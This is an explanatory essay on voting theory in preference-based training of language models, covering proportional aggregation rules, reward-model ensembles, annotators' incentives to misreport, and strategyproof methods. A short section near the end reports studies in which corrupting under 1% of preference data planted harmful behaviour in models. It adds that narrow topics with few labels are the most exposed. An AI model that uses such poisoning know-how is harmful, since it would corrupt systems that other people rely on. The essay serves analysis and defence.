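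- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each response, divided by the share of voters who rank it first, is at least some positive number α. A value of 1 means exact proportionality.
- Population-bounded manipulability: whatever rankings a group reports, the probability of its favourite is at most γ₁ × (its share of voters) + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. No group can make its favourite certain unless it contains every voter.

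Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but it needs first-place counts, which pairwise shares can't supply. The shares do set an upper limit on each count. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers y to its strongest rival, so the group can't be larger than

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y≻z) over all rivals z.

The rule gives each response a probability proportional to u(y). In Profile 1, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. In Profile 2, the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. In both profiles, these probabilities equal the responses' shares of first choices.

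This mixture also limits the welfare loss in Profile 1. It gives an average utility of 0.74 in Case 1 and 0.46 in Case 2, so the best response's average utility is at most 1.4 times the mixture's in either case. Always choosing A could raise that ratio to 1.6, and always choosing B could raise it to 3.6.

The match is not always exact. When every cell of the matrix is 0.5, each of three responses gets a probability of one third, including the one that nobody ranks first. The other two therefore get only two thirds of their proportional share. No rule based on pairwise shares can guarantee that this ratio exceeds 2/m for m responses, so the guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. A developer can still compute a lower limit from the data, because the ratio is never below 1 divided by the sum of the u values.

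Near-duplicates make the results worse. Suppose Profile 1 contains four wordings of A, and voters split evenly between any two of them. Each wording then has u = 0.5, and B's probability falls from 40% to 17% although its support hasn't changed. Merging the wordings first would prevent this.

The rule satisfies the manipulation axiom with γ₁ = γ₂ = ½, so a group with 40% of the voters can never raise its favourite above 70%. The limit for a particular profile is often tighter. In Profile 1, neither group can raise its favourite above its own share of the voters.

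### Proportionality or the majority's choice

No rule can satisfy both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. If the Condorcet winner gets all the probability, voters who rank something else first get nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter κ (their β) that lets a developer choose a point in between:

π(y) ∝ u(y)·exp(κ·u(y)).

In Profile 1, A gets 60% at κ = 0, 80% at κ = 5 and 92% at κ = 10. As κ grows without limit, the rule picks the response with the largest u. This response is the minimax winner, so in that limit the rule has the same faults as minimax.

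An experiment using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films compared the proportional rule with standard RLHF and Nash learning. Standard RLHF won 78% of comparisons against a uniformly random choice of film and Nash learning won 77%, but both left some groups with nothing (α = 0). The proportional rule won 60% with α = 0.49. Raising κ increased its win rate to 78% but reduced α to 0. By misreporting, a group could gain on average 6.1 percentage points of probability under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proportional rule at κ = 1.

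They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the rule at κ = 0 with DPO. The win rates are against the model before fine-tuning.

| Test | New rule, win rate | New rule, α | DPO, win rate | DPO, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

In the colour test, proportionality improved only slightly, while the win rate fell substantially. In the expertise test, the two methods produced almost the same results. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for the expertise and style tests and also sorted the answers into groups, which added noise. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

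Proportional answers are less suited to factual questions, because if 40% of annotators believe something false, the policy will state it 40% of the time. The policy also draws its answers at random, regardless of which user is asking. In Profile 1, the proportional mixture gives the minority its favourite answer more often, but users overall get their favourite 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if the policy always answers A.

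### An ensemble of reward models

Matching answers to users requires more than one policy. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the models that prefer y to z equals the share of annotators who do. For Profile 1, an ensemble that gives weight 0.6 to a model ranking A>B>C and weight 0.4 to a model ranking B>C>A would be perfectly calibrated.

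The developer can then fine-tune a separate policy on each reward model. The system can show a user several answers, combine them into one, pick the policy that best fits her stated preferences, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In Profile 1, letting users choose would give everyone their favourite.

A small ensemble can be accurate. If we draw k annotators at random and use each one's own preferences as a reward, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, that is at most 0.01, regardless of the number of annotators or responses. But developers don't know any annotator's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with exact vote shares.

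Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit each new one to the remaining errors, and then recompute all the weights. The method needs several annotators per pair but not their identities.

They trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four models were usually enough to match the vote shares better than any single model could if it had to pick one response outright. The gains levelled off at about six models. The single-model baseline is easy to beat because it has to treat a 60–40 vote as unanimous. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a probability of 60%, although a policy trained on it may still produce mostly one answer. The models within each ensemble ranked new responses differently, which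 suggests that they had learned different preferences. But the experiment ranked existing responses and did not fine-tune a policy for each model or ask users whether the choice helped them.

An ensemble might also include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models whose disagreement with the population is far greater than necessary, though this can make the ensemble less well calibrated. The guarantee is loose, because one version allows a squared error of 0.01 to rise to 0.12, a typical miss of 35 percentage points per pair.

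An ensemble calibrated on pairs may also lack a model that ranks some annotators' first choice first. When every cell of the matrix is 0.5, an ensemble of A>B>C and C>B>A is perfectly calibrated, even if half the annotators rank B first. Those annotators would have no policy that favours B, and only richer questions, such as asking for the best of three, would reveal the omission.

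## Testing what annotators gain by misreporting

The earlier comparisons of voting rules took every ballot at face value, but a voter can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain this way, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that very few rules qualify. Their theorem has three conditions:

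- voters may submit any ranking of the candidates;
- the rule picks exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance;
- at least three candidates can win, each on some profile.

Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always elect one particular voter's first choice. So a developer who wants to pick the single best of three or more answers can't remove every incentive to lie without ignoring all but one annotator.

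The theorem doesn't establish how often a lie would work or what the liar would need to know. Relaxing one of its conditions can make strategyproof rules possible. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and an honest ballot then elects her favorite candidate.

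### False ballots in the two profiles

In Profile 1, Borda elects B with 1.4 points to A's 1.2. The 60% who rank A>B>C can report A>C>B instead, which takes one point from B on each false ballot. Once more than 20% of all voters do this, A overtakes B.

This tactic can backfire. If all 60% move B to last place, the other 40% can respond by reporting C>B>A. C then wins with 1.4 points to A's 1.2, although every voter prefers B to C. A's supporters can prevent this only by keeping the false ballots below 40% of the total, which takes some coordination.

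A Condorcet method elects A from the honest ballots in Profile 1. The other 40% can't change that, because A beats each rival 60–40 whatever they report.

Voters can also gain by misreporting under Condorcet methods. In Profile 2, minimax elects A, the last choice of the 35% who rank B>C>A. If they all report C>B>A instead, C beats both rivals 60–40 and wins, an outcome they prefer to A. C still wins if only slightly more than 15% of all voters misreport this way, because B's majority over C then becomes the weakest in the cycle.

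| Profile and rule | Honest winner | False report | Share of all voters needed | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Borda | B | A>B>C voters report A>C>B | Over 20% | A |
| 1, any Condorcet method | A | None works | – | – |
| 2, Borda | B | A>B>C voters report A>C>B | Between 5% and 20% | A |
| 2, minimax | A | B>C>A voters report C>B>A | Over 15% | C |

Condorcet methods have one general protection against misreporting. Suppose the honest votes have a Condorcet winner W, and a group of voters would rather have X. They already vote for X over W, so no lie can make X beat W. They can get X elected only by making W lose or tie against some third candidate, which leaves the reported votes without a Condorcet winner. A developer could notice that there is no Condorcet winner, though honest votes can produce a cycle too. The Borda lie in Profile 1 can't be noticed this way, because A beats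 both rivals before and after it.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends Condorcet-consistent rules as less manipulable than Borda-like averaging. That is plausible when a Condorcet winner exists, but it isn't true for every group on every profile. In Profile 2, the 35% gain by lying under minimax but have no reason to lie under Borda, which already elects their favourite. Maximal lotteries don't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues prove that they violate the bound on group manipulation, as Borda does.

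### From ballots to labels

Under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from voting theory that annotators can therefore have the same incentive to lie as Borda voters, but they did not test this on annotators.

In Profile 1, A's supporters need to lie only when comparing B with C, by choosing C. Lying can help them even if too few of them do it to change the top response. Suppose the base model produces all three responses equally often and β = 5. With honest labels, the trained policy produces B about 4.6 times as often as A. If 10% of voters lie about B and C, the ratio falls to about 2.1. If 25% do, the policy produces A about 1.4 times as often as B.

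A labeller who sees only a few pairs has less scope to gain by misreporting than a voter who ranks every response. If her favourite is one of the two responses shown, an honest answer helps it most, at least when each response has its own score. She can gain by lying only on pairs that leave out her favourite, which she may never see, and she has to know which of the two responses is the stronger rival.

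Dividing the pairs among many people doesn't reduce the influence of a large group that misreports, though. If 25% of labellers would choose C whenever they saw B and C, the vote shares would on average be the same as if each of those labellers had submitted a false ranking.

Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will combine the votes. But they warn that a developer often can't guarantee such ignorance, just as secrecy alone often can't keep a computer system secure.

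### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each value responses by a weighted sum of features. In one example, two labellers each care about only one feature, say detail for the first and warmth for the second. Response X has ½ of each, and response Y has ¾ detail and no warmth. A method that maximises total welfare picks X. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the method picks Y. Her utility rises from ½ to ¾, the other labeller's falls from ½ to zero, and the total falls from 1 to ¾.

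In a more extreme example, a single labeller reduces total welfare almost to zero. She pretends to care only about a feature that matters to nobody but is plentiful in the response she slightly prefers. This works because the method lets her claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. Both examples concern research methods that estimate each labeller's rewards separately. In ordinary pooled training, a labeller's influence also depends on her share of the labels.

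Preventing such lies can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a deterministic strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or always choose between the same two responses.

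- Suppose it follows a labeller who values X at 1 and Y at just under 1, while everyone else values X at 0 and Y at 1. It picks X, for a total of 1, when Y would have given nearly k.
- If it always chooses between the same two responses, both may be almost worthless to everyone.

The bound extends to methods that use chance. The difficult case is when each labeller has a different favourite but all of them value the same second choice almost as highly. Choosing a randomly drawn labeller's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k.

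Suppose we draw one of k labellers at random and choose her favourite response. If nobody assigns a negative value to any response, this achieves on average at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, because each labeller gets her favourite with probability at least 1/k. With ten labellers, that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible welfare, though the loss is small when they mostly agree.

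### Using medians

The median is strategyproof, meaning that no evaluator can gain by lying, if each evaluator only wants the result to be as close as possible to her own rating. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three evaluators who honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first reports 0 instead, she lowers the average to 4, closer to her true rating, but the median stays at 6.

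Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward training in three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from her own comparisons.
2. Take the median weight on each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

If the policy can adjust every feature independently of the others, the method would be exactly strategyproof without estimation error. Under the same assumption, with n comparisons per labeller, the bound on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided her comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

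They also claim that the policy's welfare approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of a large group is close to its average, which is true for symmetric preferences but false in general. In the college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant helps users on average but leaves the median user worse off. The method would leave the grant out no matter how many users were asked, because a method that ignores exaggerated preferences also ignores strong ones that are real.

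### Deciding each question separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat a model's work as a list of separate choices between two options. For each choice, their voting-by-issues rules count how many people prefer each option, ignoring how strongly they feel. More support for an option can never make the model less likely to choose it, and the model always chooses an option that everyone supports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such rules are strategyproof when utilities are linear in the features. Each choice works like an election with two candidates, so a vote between B and C does not affect A.

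They also prove that pooled reward training approaches such a rule if labellers always pick the option they prefer, the training questions match those the model will face, and the model chooses between two options with the probabilities its fitted scores predict.

This is compatible with the incentive to lie under Borda because the two results assume different uses of the scores. In Profile 1, lying about B and C makes the model choose A over B more often and A over C less often, by the same amount. It also makes the model choose C over B more often, which A's supporters dislike, so they lose overall. They gain only if further training pushes the policy towards whichever response has the highest score. Most chatbot training does this, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

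One strategyproof rule is to follow the preferences of a randomly drawn person. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that its worst-case welfare loss has no limit, because a mild majority preference can override a small group's strong one. They then estimated its effect from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because the data contained no such conflicts. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot dataset would still have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this was also true under pooled training and under the welfare-maximising policy. The researchers used preferences fitted to the annotators' choices, and they did not test whether anyone would lie.

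### Charging labellers for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging each labeller for the harm her report does to the others. In the detail and warmth example, the first labeller gains ¼ by lying and the other loses ½. A charge of ½ would therefore remove the first labeller's benefit from lying.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) tests a payment scheme on Llama-2 7B, using reward models for qualities such as harmlessness and humour in place of people. These simulated participants could gain by misreporting when there were no payments, but the payments made truthful reporting their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and few annotators would probably accept a job that might charge them money based on the preferences they report.

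*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, an older approach that pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's. A crude version that rewards only agreement would give annotators with unusual tastes a reason to hide them.

### How much a few labels can change

Experiments with deliberately corrupted feedback show that a small number of labels can have a large effect. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), one ordinary user's prompts and ratings changed a model's behaviour, including the facts it stated, for everyone. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which altering less than 1% of the preference data planted harmful behaviour in a model. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), small amounts of corrupted data also had disproportionately large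 effects in a benchmark of many models.

These shares are far below the 20% of voters that A's supporters need in Profile 1. One likely reason is that the experimenters targeted narrow behaviours that had few honest labels in the dataset. Someone who supplies 1% of all labels may supply most of those on an obscure topic. Changing the voting rule wouldn't help much on such a topic, because it has few other votes.

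### Evidence about paid annotators

None of these theorems and experiments measures how often paid annotators lie to steer a model. Researchers corrupted the labels themselves, and the strategic participants existed only in mathematical models or simulations. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) raises only the possibility that workers misreport to increase their influence or payment.

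Research on real annotators has also studied a different problem, carelessness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judged nine pairs of responses, two of which were check questions with a nearly certain answer, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Check questions can catch someone who isn't reading, but an annotator who wants to steer the model can answer them honestly and lie on the rest.

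*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains why poor work is hard to detect in preference data. There is usually no true label to compare an answer with, and the finished model's performance reveals little about any one annotator. For the same reasons, a strategic answer can look just like an honest but unusual preference. Researchers could test for strategic answers better by asking the same annotators about the same pairs twice, and telling them in only one round that their answers will train a model they care about. If the answers changed more than they do when people simply repeat the task, that would suggest strategic labelling.

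A developer can also measure how vulnerable a dataset is without knowing whether anyone is lying. To do this, the developer reverses votes on pairs that don't include a given response, refits the reward model, and finds the smallest number of reversals that puts that response first. In Profile 1, A ranks first once more than 20% of the votes on B against C are reversed, which is about 7% of all labels if annotators compare every pair equally often.
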